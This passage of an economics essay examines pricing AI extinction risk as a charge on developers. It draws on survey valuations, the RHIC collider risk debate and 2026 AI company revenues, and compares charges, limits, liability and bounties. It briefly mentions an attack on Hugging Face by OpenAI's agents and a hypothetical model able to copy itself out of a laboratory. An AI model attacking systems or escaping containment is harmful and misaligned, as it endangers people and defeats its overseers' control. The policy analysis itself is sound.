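| A third | $82 quadrillion | $82 billion |
| A tenth | $272 quadrillion | $272 billion |

The $83 billion rate falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for the rate. The respondents were also allocating the whole world's income, and none of them had to consider how their own household would manage on a tenth less. They believed that the world already spent 2 percent, about $2.5 trillion a year at present output, which suggests that they had little sense of the sums involved, though some may have been thinking of military spending or climate policy. Spending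 to reduce catastrophic risks from AI was around $50 million in 2020, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*.

Opinion polls on AI are more common, but polls about rules don't show how much people would pay for them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely American voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but a voter who wants the switch might be willing to pay $5 a year for it or $5,000.

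### Insensitivity to scale

Even a survey that asked people for their own money would face the problem that their offers may barely change with the size of the benefit. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Respondents were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds thus raised the average offer by only a tenth. Critics pointed out that respondents had also read that even the largest number was only about 2 percent of the bird population, so all three may have looked small.

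People seem to treat human lives in much the same way. In January 2023 Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for reducing the risk to become society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk of everyone dying in a city of a million people. This comparison was meant to show how much larger the loss of humanity would be, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent.

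But the world has 8,300 times as many people as the city. Someone who counted every life equally, and who would make saving the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain, should set the threshold for humanity at 0.012 percent. The median respondent's threshold was nearly 800 times that, even right after thinking about the city.

This insensitivity to the size of the risk is a serious problem for setting a charge, because V is a payment divided by a change in risk. If someone would pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and the same $100 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance, V is $100 million per life in the first case and $100,000 in the second. The Hamilton survey had the same weakness, and the risk an AI developer adds may be thousands of times smaller than the risks in the survey.

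### Other problems with the answers

Answers also depend on which other problems respondents are considering. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. In two further experiments, respondents divided limited resources between extinction risk and everyday problems on a scale from −3 to +3. The untreated group in January 2023 leaned towards extinction risk (+0.54), while the one in March leaned towards everyday problems (−0.68). The figure of 11 percent of world income came from the sample that considered extinction alone, so it would probably be lower if people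 first had to fund hospitals and schools.

Answers also depend on how large respondents think the existing risk is. *317. The worth of wildlife* (2019) reports that many surveys on threatened animals left out how likely the species was to die out without intervention, which respondents need to know to give a meaningful answer. People's own estimates of the risk of human extinction vary widely. In earlier work by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. That median is three times the median Americans gave Coleman and colleagues for extinction from all causes. The samples and wording differ, but the risk from AI alone cannot exceed the risk from all causes. To someone who believes the risk is 15 percent, reducing it by one chance in a million will seem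 negligible.

Some people answer zero as a protest. A woman who thinks an AI company has no right to endanger her may refuse to pay anything to remove the danger, just as the brickworks' neighbours might refuse to buy its owner a filter. Her answer doesn't measure how bad she thinks extinction would be. Analysts can ask people why they answered zero and drop the protesters, but this leaves a sample of people who accept that they should pay. If analysts ask about compensation instead, protesters may name an impossibly large sum for the same reason.

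People also have no experience of paying for human survival, whereas someone who overpays for a water filter can learn from it and pay less next time. Without that experience, people's answers may depend on how familiar and appealing they find what they are asked to value. This appears to happen with animals, since the average willingness to pay in the wildlife studies was $572 for charismatic species and $106 for the rest.

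### The case for asking anyway

These are good reasons to distrust any particular number, but wages can't replace surveys here, because they reflect only risks to the workers themselves. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between dying alone and dying with everybody else, because his own life ends either way. The difference matters only to people who care about their descendants, who can live on after an ordinary death but not after extinction. A survey is the most direct way to find out how much, if anything, people would pay for the sake of later generations.

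In *Brief survey*, Milan informally asked blog readers what proportion of their income they would give up to delay extinction by 1,000 years if it would otherwise happen in 1,000 years. Nobody alive today would gain from the delay, so any payment would be for the sake of later people. The post drew 18 comments, far too few to give an estimate, but economists could put the same question to a proper sample.

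They could also adapt the three outcomes by asking one group what it would pay to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and another what it would pay to remove a 1 in 8,000 chance of one that kills 80 percent, after which humanity recovers. Everyone's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 in both cases. If the average offers were $1,300 and $1,000, the extra $300 would be what people would pay for humanity's survival, beyond what they would pay to prevent the deaths. Dividing it by 1 in 10,000 gives $3 million per person, which would add about $25 billion to the charge rate. Insensitivity to scale would distort this result less, because the result depends on the difference between the offers and the two probabilities are close.

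Such a survey would still have to state the risk of extinction from other causes. Growiec and Prettner find that a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more, even if they care about their descendants. Respondents who think humanity will probably go extinct anyway may therefore offer little to protect its future, even if they value it highly.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend as much for the sake of later generations as living people are willing to pay. They add that those who care more about the long-term future can try to persuade the rest. There is some evidence that persuasion works, since about two sentences on recovery doubled the share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad. But when Coleman and colleagues gave Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighing probabilities against consequences, the training did not change the priority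 they gave extinction. If persuasion did raise what people would pay, the charge would rise too, just as V rises when workers demand more pay for dangerous jobs.

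## Particle colliders as a precedent

Surveys and wages give prices for extinction risk in general. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and law professor, did a full cost-benefit analysis for one research project in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, with a probability, a value per life and a list of benefits. The project was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 to recreate matter as it was in the universe's first microsecond. Posner asked whether the physics was worth the chance of destroying the Earth.

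Physicists had faced a similar question during the wartime atomic bomb project. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. If a one-in-a-million risk is valued at $83 billion, his limit corresponds to $249 billion. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation that could have produced Compton's figure. The physicist Hans Bethe told Kent that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large.

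### The killer strangelet

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would be a lump of matter containing roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. Nobody has observed one. For RHIC to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to exist, and the collider would have to make one that survived long enough to come to rest. It would then attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, describes the end result as a sphere of strange matter about 100 metres across, which would promptly explode.

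There are good theoretical reasons to think this is impossible. A lump with equal numbers of the three kinds of quark would have no net charge. But strange quarks are heavier than the other two, so a stable lump should contain slightly fewer of them and have a positive charge. It would then repel other nuclei and stop growing. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta 2008) reports that dedicated searches at Brookhaven and CERN found no strangelets.

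### What the Moon and the stars rule out

Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists to review the danger, and they looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon's bare surface for more than four billion years, and some of those collisions resemble the ones at RHIC. Let p be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, M the number of relevant collisions on the Moon and R the number planned at RHIC. The expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is p × M. Since the Moon is still there, that number is probably not much above one, so

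risk from RHIC = p × R ≤ R ÷ M

Under the panel's least favourable assumptions, M was about 100,000 times R, which puts the risk over RHIC's planned ten years at no more than 1 in 100,000. Two sets of more favourable assumptions gave upper limits of 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 50 billion.

A group of physicists connected with CERN saw a weakness in this argument. Two beams that collide head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest, whereas one created by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move through the rock at high speed and might break up before doing any harm. The group therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Some of the strangelets produced there would drift into gas clouds that later form stars, and would make those stars explode. Astronomers see too few supernovae for that to happen often, so the group put the risk from RHIC below 2 in 100 million over the ten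 years.

Both arguments depend on assumptions about particles that nobody has seen. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) describes ways they could fail. If only collisions between two nuclei as heavy as gold make strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit on the risk, because too few such collisions have happened there. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, one made on Earth could be fatal, while almost none made in space would survive to reach a star.

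Even if the assumptions hold, the lunar limits are weaker than they look. If the expected number of dangerous strangelets over the Moon's lifetime were one, the Moon would still have a 37 percent chance of surviving. That chance falls to 5 percent only when the expected number is three, so a regulator who wanted 95 percent confidence would have to triple each limit.

### Kent's expected deaths

The world had about 6 billion people at the time. Kent multiplied:

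0.00000002 × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths

0.00001 × 6 billion = 60,000 expected deaths

The first figure comes from the supernova limit and is worth $1.2 billion at $10 million a life. The second comes from the weakest lunar limit and is worth $600 billion. In its first draft, the Brookhaven panel called a limit of about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, "a comfortable margin of error". The panel withdrew that description after Kent objected, but as far as he knew, the laboratory never sought new approval based on the revised case.

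Kent doubts that any politician would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders. A risk at the supernova limit has the same expected number of deaths, so it is at least as bad unless people prefer a gamble with everybody's life to a known number of deaths. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Every calculation of a charge on extinction risk starts with that multiplication, and nobody who rejects it has offered another way to compare a tiny chance of killing everyone with an ordinary accident.

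To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent turned to British rules on radioactive waste. The guidelines of the National Radiological Protection Board called for reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five:

0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 expected deaths a year

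0.000005 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

So to meet the same standard, a risk to all humanity should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If we also count the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years, the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

The step from five people to 6 billion is open to question. The waste rule limits the risk to each exposed person, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction exposes each person to a one-in-a-million risk, so the rule could be read as allowing a risk a billion times higher than Kent's limit. He is right that the number of people should matter, but he started from a very strict rule. At today's population and $10 million a life, a project at his limit would owe a Pigouvian charge of $83 a year. A charge would allow larger risks if somebody were willing to pay for them, while Kent's limit would stop nearly all of them.

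Kent partly accepts the objection that he leaves out benefits. RHIC might contribute to some discovery that saves many lives, and when the risk is 10⁻¹⁵, even a remote chance of that matters. According to a calculation in a post about CERN's Large Hadron Collider on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying mankind would be worth taking if the collider otherwise made every life better by about a billionth. In money, that improvement is one cent per person, or $83 million for the world. Kent answers that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and the public had heard that the risk was negligible.

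Some officials proposed comparing the risk from RHIC with the risk from asteroids, which may have about a one in a billion chance of causing extinction each year. Kent finds this unconvincing, because a natural risk doesn't justify adding another. Similarly, the fact that everyone dies eventually wouldn't justify an industry killing 10,000 bystanders a year.

### A bound is not an estimate

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The Moon's survival rules out large risks but is consistent with any smaller one, including zero, which Kent thinks is the true value if current theory is right.

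He argues that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. This is a sensible test of whether the bound is reassuring, but a charge should be based on the mean risk rather than the bound. A regulator who was 99.9 percent sure that strangelets were impossible, and otherwise assumed the full 2 in 100 million, would estimate the risk at 2 in 100 billion and charge RHIC about $1.2 million.

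Kapusta makes a related point by contrasting the risk from RHIC with a lottery. If a lottery sells 5 million tickets, one of them wins. A 1 in 5 million risk from RHIC instead measures physicists' uncertainty about whether the laws of nature allow a killer strangelet. It does not mean that one collider in 5 million destroys its planet. If the laws forbid killer strangelets, the collider can run for ever without producing one.

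### Posner's calculation

According to Parson, Posner chose a single probability between the two teams' figures, 1 in 10 million a year. This is close to the simple average of 1 in 5 million, from a version of the Brookhaven study, and 1 in 500 million, from CERN. Both of those figures are upper bounds, so Posner's average is also an upper bound, although he used it as an estimate.

For the loss he counted 6 billion people, doubled the number as a rough allowance for later generations, and valued each life at $50,000:

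12 billion × $50,000 = $600 trillion

$600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million a year

That comes to about $500 million over ten years, discounted at 3 percent. He put the benefits of the research at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the decade, and the cost of the collider at $1.7 billion. On these figures, RHIC's net benefit was $400 million before counting the risk and minus $100 million after.

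Hemel's review for the Harvard Crimson, *The End of the World As We Know It?*, gives the 1 in 10 million as the risk for the whole decade. On that reading, the expected loss would be only about $50 million and RHIC would pass easily. Posner must have used Parson's yearly figure, because only that produces the $500 million.

The benefits were a guess, and Posner suspected that the true figure was near zero or negative. On his numbers, the risk of ending the world affects whether the collider was worth building only if the benefits were between $200 million and about $260 million a year. Below that range, the collider would not have repaid its cost even if it were perfectly safe, and above it, the collider would have been worth building despite the risk.

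### $50,000 a life

The range is narrow because Posner put such a low value on lives. His $600 trillion figure for human extinction is lower than his figures for two smaller disasters. For a bioterror attack that killed 100 million Americans, he used $7 million a life and added $300 trillion for other harm, for a total of $1 quadrillion. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports the same total from a talk he gave. For an asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million a life, for a total of $3 quadrillion.

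Lower incomes abroad could explain the drop from $7 million to $2 million. The drop from $2 million to $50,000 comes from Posner's rule for small probabilities, which cuts the value of a life about a hundredfold once the chance of death is below one in a million. The cut doesn't apply to the asteroid that kills 1.5 billion, which has a probability of about 1 in 250,000 a year, or to a bioterror attack, which he thought was much more likely than two in a million.

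His reasons were that studies of V do not cover such small risks, that people tend to ignore them, and that the price people demand for bearing a risk is not proportional to it. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, explains the last with Russian roulette. Someone might accept $7,000 for a 1 in 1,000 risk, but would want far more than 167 times that for a 1 in 6 risk. This is true, and it concerns large risks. The formula Stone reproduces from the book gives the value of avoiding a risk r as

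v = r ÷ (1 − r)¹⁰

At a risk of 1 in 6, the value per unit of risk is about six times as high as for very small risks, but it changes by only 1 percent between risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. Posner's own formula therefore supports a constant value of life for small risks, as the standard theory does. Parson finds none of the three reasons remotely persuasive, and Hemel reports that the philosopher Peter Singer called the argument "bizarre".

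The best of the three reasons is that people ignore tiny risks. That may well be how they behave, but it reflects their difficulty with small numbers rather than how much they want to live. The rule would also be easy to exploit. With V at $10 million, an AI developer whose system added two chances in a million of extinction would owe $166 billion. If it could split the work into four releases that each added half a chance in a million, all four would fall below the threshold and the total bill would be $1.7 billion.

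The next table repeats Posner's calculation with V at $10 million, keeping his doubling for later generations, his discount rate and his $400 million of net benefit.

| Chance of catastrophe a year | Where it comes from | Net value at $50,000 a life | Net value at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Weakest lunar bound | −$4.7 billion | −$1 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner | −$100 million | −$102 billion |
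| 1 in 500 million | Supernova bound | +$390 million | −$1.6 billion |
| 1 in 500 billion | Strongest lunar bound | +$400 million | +$398 million |

With the usual value of life, RHIC's expected losses exceed its benefits even at the supernova bound. It would break even at a risk of about 1 in 2.6 billion a year. Leaving out later generations halves the losses but changes none of the verdicts in the last column. The collider therefore fails the cost-benefit test if one treats the bounds as estimates of the risk, but passes if one trusts the theory enough to put the true risk well below them.

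### The replies

Physicists mostly trusted the theory. Those at Harvard told Hemel that the risk was effectively zero. One of them, Gary Feldman, said that weighing risks against benefits is unhelpful when the risk is that close to zero. This is a reasonable defence of RHIC, but it assumes the answer to the disputed question of how close to zero a careful outsider should put the risk. Kapusta knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried, but he admitted that he could not prove the Large Hadron Collider safe.

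CERN published safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. Both concluded that it posed no danger, and both relied heavily on the fact that cosmic rays have produced higher-energy collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years.

Parson objects to the method more than to the answer. He shows that defensible changes to the inputs can easily reverse the verdict, and he doubts that anyone would use such a calculation except to justify a choice already made. The only way to limit the danger is to give up a branch of research, and he thinks people's views on that depend on whether they value restraint or the pursuit of knowledge more. He does credit the exercise with forcing people to ask what the collider is good for.

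His criticism of Posner's $100 million is fair, because that figure is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, but it does less damage to the calculation as a whole. The table shows that once a life is worth $10 million, the value of the physics hardly matters and the result depends almost entirely on the probability. A government can therefore concentrate on estimating the probability better. Kent thinks that more theoretical work and some cautious trial experiments could have greatly lowered the bounds on it before RHIC ran at full power.

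Posner wanted Congress to consider a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival, partly because he thought the Brookhaven reviewers had strong reasons to want the experiment to go ahead. He also cited a proposal by the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero for two teams, one to assess the experiment objectively and one to try to prove it dangerous. Kapusta replies that physicists enjoy attacking each other's work, but he accepts that a lawyer would want both sides argued.

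### When the safety argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a general point about such assessments, with the Large Hadron Collider as their example. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the risk if its argument is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe X, given an argument A, is

P(X) = P(X if A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X if A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

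Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report. A charge based on the report's figure would be $83 million, and a charge based on the full probability would be about $8.4 billion. Lowering the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the full probability, but a second, independent argument could change it a great deal.

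The collider literature suggests that flaws are common. The Brookhaven panel misjudged what its first bounds implied. Kent misstated the weakest bound by a factor of two and corrected it in 2015, after a reader queried it. Parson found a tenfold arithmetic error in Posner's calculation for abrupt climate change. Bomb designers have made worse errors. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

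A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the last number in the formula should often be small. It probably is for strangelets, because several separate things would all have to go wrong. But someone still has to estimate the number, and safety reports rarely include an estimate.

### What carries over to AI

An AI company's safety case is the same kind of argument and needs the same correction. If the company calculates a risk of one in a billion, but a regulator sees a 1 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed and a 1 percent chance of extinction if it is, the increment is 100 in a million and the charge is $8.3 trillion. Kent's advice on procedure also applies. He wanted society to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to assess its risk.

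The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions similar to RHIC's, but there is no comparable natural record for powerful AI systems. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier AI releases, which gives much weaker limits on the risk. If every release carried the same risk, 1,000 releases without a catastrophe would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of each was below about 0.3 percent. The charge at that limit is $249 trillion. New systems are also more capable than old ones, so the record may not apply to them.

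There is also no theory that predicts AI will be safe. Physicists could explain why a strangelet should repel nuclei, and almost all of them put the danger at or near zero. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in December 2024. Posner's critics could say that he had multiplied an enormous loss by a probability that was really zero. That objection is much harder to make about AI while so many of the people who build it think the probability is above zero.

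The American government owned RHIC and could have stopped it, although CERN was already planning similar collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The government would have gained little by charging RHIC for the risk, because the money would only have moved between public accounts. An AI developer would have to raise the money for such a charge from its customers or investors.

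## When the charge exceeds a developer's revenue

How much a developer could raise depends first on what its customers pay. Dividing a year's revenue by the extinction loss gives the break-even increment, the added probability of extinction at which the charge for a year equals the revenue for that year:

break-even increment = yearly revenue ÷ L

OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year. If everyone alive counts at $10 million, L is $83 quadrillion, and the break-even increment is

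$50 billion ÷ $83 quadrillion = 0.0000006

or about 1 in 1.7 million. It is this small because OpenAI earns very little for each person it might endanger. Spread over 8.3 billion people, $50 billion is $6 a head, and $6 is what someone with a V of $10 million would pay to avoid a 1 in 1.7 million risk of death.

### Three developers' revenues

OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026 was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that was widely assumed. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors started from $40 billion in August and added reported growth of 70 percent, although OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualised revenue differently. Revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*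 (2026). The correction moves the break-even increment from 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 1.7 million, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about any developer's Δp.

Anthropic's figures are firmer, because it had to publish them before selling shares. It took in $17 billion from July to September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $127.6 billion in the same months (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre*). The table shows both amounts multiplied by four to estimate yearly revenue. None of the three is an audited yearly figure.

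| Developer | Yearly revenue | Basis | Break-even, Americans only | Break-even, world, income-scaled | Break-even, world, $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion | Company's own measure, from unnamed sources, unaudited | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | Third quarter × 4, unaudited | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
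| Alphabet | $510 billion | Third quarter × 4, unaudited | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

Advertising, which brought in $82 billion of the quarter's revenue, inflates Alphabet's figure. Alphabet's cloud business, which sells AI among other things, took in $30.7 billion, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). On that revenue alone, the break-even increment at the uniform rate is about 1 in 680,000.

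Revenue overstates what a developer could pay, because the developer has other expenses. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations, it had a margin of 15 percent, or about $10 billion a year. That would cover the charge for a 1 in 8 million risk of extinction. OpenAI has no surplus and expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*.

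A developer whose revenue can't cover the charge might raise the money from investors. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering ever (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That is slightly less than the charge for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

A government could take no more from a company's owners than the company is worth. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, which would cover the charge on a 15-in-a-million chance of extinction at the uniform rate, or about 370 in a million if only Americans count. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion at the opening price on its first day of trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That would cover 24 in a million at the uniform rate, or about 590 in a million if only Americans count. By 1 December,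 after sharp swings in the share price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026).

No government could collect that much in practice. The developer's share price reflects the profits investors expect from future models, so it would collapse once they learned of the charge. A government could also take a company's value only once, but a yearly charge would be due every year.

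### Comparison with the risk estimates

In 2022, the superforecasters' median forecast was a 0.38 percent risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Because the revenue figure is for one year, the risk must be annual too, and over 78 years it averages about 49 in a million a year. That is the risk from all developers together, so the table shows what share of the annual risk OpenAI's work would have to contribute for the company's charge to exceed its revenue.

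| Estimate of total AI extinction risk | Average per year | Americans only | World, income-scaled | World, $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 49 in a million | 30% | 7% | 1.2% |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 385 in a million | 4% | 0.9% | 0.16% |
| Jones, 1%, spread over ten years | 1,000 in a million | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Hubinger, 10% within a decade | 10,000 in a million | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.006% |

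The AI Impacts medians of 5 and 10 percent can't go in the table, because that question had no time limit.

On the lowest of these estimates, with foreigners left out, OpenAI could probably pay. In every other row, it would owe more than its revenue if it added even a twentieth of the risk. These figures rely on an average, and most people who worry about AI expect the risk to rise as systems improve, so this year's share may be far below that average. If it were a hundredth of the superforecasters' average, the whole industry would be adding about a one-in-two-million chance of extinction this year, and OpenAI could pay the entire industry's charge.

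### A charge that works as a ban

A developer compares the charge on a model with what it expects that model to earn, rather than with its whole revenue. If the charge is higher, the developer drops the model and the government collects nothing. The charge in effect bans the model in its present form, but the developer can still try to make it safer.

Suppose a new model would bring in $60 billion a year and cost $45 billion to run, and would add one chance in a million of extinction for each year of use. In billions of dollars, the developer's result is

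60 − 45 − 83 = −68

Now suppose that $4 billion a year spent on testing and containment would cut the added risk to one in ten million. The charge falls to $8.3 billion, and the result is

60 − 45 − 4 − 8.3 = +2.7

The developer stays in business, and the expected harm falls by nine-tenths. The developer would have paid up to $6.7 billion for the same precautions. If they had cost more, it would have given up the model. That would have been the right decision, because the model would have been worth less than the sum of its running costs, the cost of the precautions and the remaining harm.

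If the model had started at ten chances in a million, the same tenfold improvement would have left a charge of $83 billion, and the developer still would not have released it. A developer so far above the threshold gains nothing from cutting its risk by half, or even by nine-tenths. It has to cut the risk about a hundredfold or work on something else.

Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, argues that the choice for existential risks is always between prohibition and no intervention. In his model, a regulator decides how much to spend on protection, up to some maximum, and the best amount is either nothing or the maximum. He finds prohibition reasonable for high-risk uses because the danger is so hard to quantify. But he assumes that every unit of protection removes the same amount of risk at the same cost, so if one unit is worth buying, all of them are.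 Precautions usually get more expensive as the easy ones run out, so an intermediate amount can be best, like the $4 billion in the example.

Herzog also estimates the cost of what he calls normal AI risks. He puts their probability at 0.002 to 0.006 percent over a century and their cost at $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. Spread evenly over the century, that is $14 billion to $43 billion a year for all developers together, which the three companies in the table could cover from revenue. A charge on AI risk would therefore force developers to close only if the probability were high enough.

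### An error of ten

The developer in the example, with its precautions in place, earns $11 billion a year before the charge. If the true increment is one in ten million and the regulator estimates it at one in a million, the developer closes. The world loses the $11 billion and avoids $8.3 billion of expected harm, so the mistake costs $2.7 billion a year, plus whatever users gained beyond the price they paid.

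Underestimating the increment in risk is worse than overestimating it. If the true increment is one in a million and the regulator puts it at one in ten million, the developer pays $8.3 billion and keeps operating, doing $83 billion of expected harm to earn $11 billion. The expected net loss to the world is $72 billion a year.

A tenfold error in estimating the risk is modest in this field, and it matters only when the charge is near the most a developer could pay. If a regulator mistakes a risk of one in a billion for one in 100 million, it charges $830 million instead of $83 million, which the developer can still pay. At a risk of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, the charge closes the developer either way. Scarce expertise should therefore go to the models whose estimated charge is within about a factor of ten of what their developers could afford.

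### Would a limit work better?

If the regulator is so unsure, it might do better to set a maximum risk and forget about prices. Martin Weitzman, the author of the dismal theorem, gave the standard answer in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He considered a regulator who does not know what it costs firms to cut pollution, and asked whether a charge or a limit does less damage when the regulator guesses wrong. In simplified form, the advantage of the charge is

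σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here c is how steeply the cost of each further cut rises, b is how steeply the value of each further cut falls, and σ measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. A charge is better than a limit when c is larger than b, and worse when c is smaller.

For extinction risk, b is practically zero, because each chance in a million removed is worth $83 billion, whether it is the first or the fifth, until the probabilities become very large. Suppose the cost of removing risk starts at either $13 billion or $53 billion per chance in a million, with equal odds, and rises by $50 billion for each further chance in a million removed. A charge of $83 billion per chance in a million leads the developer to remove 1.4 chances in a million if its costs are low and 0.6 if they are high, which is the right amount in both cases. A limit based on average costs would require it to remove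 exactly one, which is too little if its costs are low and too much if they are high. Either error wastes $4 billion. The formula gives the same loss with σ at 20, c at 50 and b at zero.

So the textbook result favours the charge, but it assumes that the regulator can measure what it is charging for. Nobody can measure a model's Δp directly, and a limit on Δp would need the same doubtful estimate as a charge on it.

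A regulator can measure computing power or a model's score on tests of dangerous skills, but harm may rise very unevenly with either measure. Suppose a model is almost harmless until it can copy itself out of a laboratory, and very dangerous afterwards. If the charge for each point on the test were slightly too low, a developer could pay to go past that level, which a limit set just below it would prevent. This seems the best argument for combining a charge with a ban above some measured level of danger.

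A limit also applies equally to rich and poor companies. Under a charge, Alphabet could pay for about ten times as much risk as OpenAI, mostly with money from advertising. A company that cares only about profit wouldn't spend more on the charge than the model earns, but one that wants to beat its rivals might.

### Damages for near misses

Weil prefers liability to a tax. Under his proposal, courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The award would cover both the harm done and the uninsurable risk the developer took. He seems to have in mind events like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

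For the developer to expect the right bill in advance, the extra damages have to be

award = Δp × L ÷ q

where q is the chance that a near miss happens and ends in a judgment. If a system adds one chance in a million of extinction and q is 1 in 100, the award is $8.3 trillion. OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, so it could lose at most that much, and its expected payment beforehand is $12.5 billion instead of $83 billion. About 85 percent of the incentive disappears.

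Liability therefore meets the same obstacle as a charge, but at a lower level of risk. A charge paid in advance would equal OpenAI's entire value at an extinction risk of 15 in a million. If q is 1 in 100, damages would equal it at a risk of 0.15 in a million. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, but this would hardly help because policies are limited to about $10 billion.

Liability provides better evidence of Δp than a regulator has before launch, because a court can examine the logs of a failed containment. But a developer whose dangerous system gives no warning would pay nothing. Advocacy groups are already testing how far courts will extend liability when no accident has occurred. Moran reports, for example, that Anthropic faces a lawsuit alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

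### Bounties

The economist Robin Hanson proposes that private bounty hunters enforce the law. Anyone who proved an offence would collect the fine, and everyone would have to carry insurance that pays their fines, which would give insurers a reason to monitor their customers. Hanson sets the fine at the expected harm divided by the chance of detection, the same division Weil uses in another setting. *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, on the Extinction Bounties website, applies the idea to AI and puts the expected harm from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction at $82 billion. If bounty hunters caught half of all offenders, the fine would be $164 billion.

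The website calls such sums "far, far too large to impose" and proposes fines of around $1 million for developing new frontier models. Hunters could file again if the work continued, in the extreme case for each person every day. The website argues that people able to do this work have many other career options, and that few would choose one likely to bankrupt them within weeks.

At that rate, a laboratory with 5,000 staff would owe $5 billion a day, enough to use up a valuation of $1.25 trillion in 250 days. The argument about careers is sound, because a penalty meant to stop an activity only has to exceed what people gain from it, and a researcher gains far less than $82 billion. But such a penalty is the same for a model that adds one chance in a million of extinction as for one that adds one in a billion. It suits a government that has already decided to ban frontier development and needs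 a way to enforce the ban.

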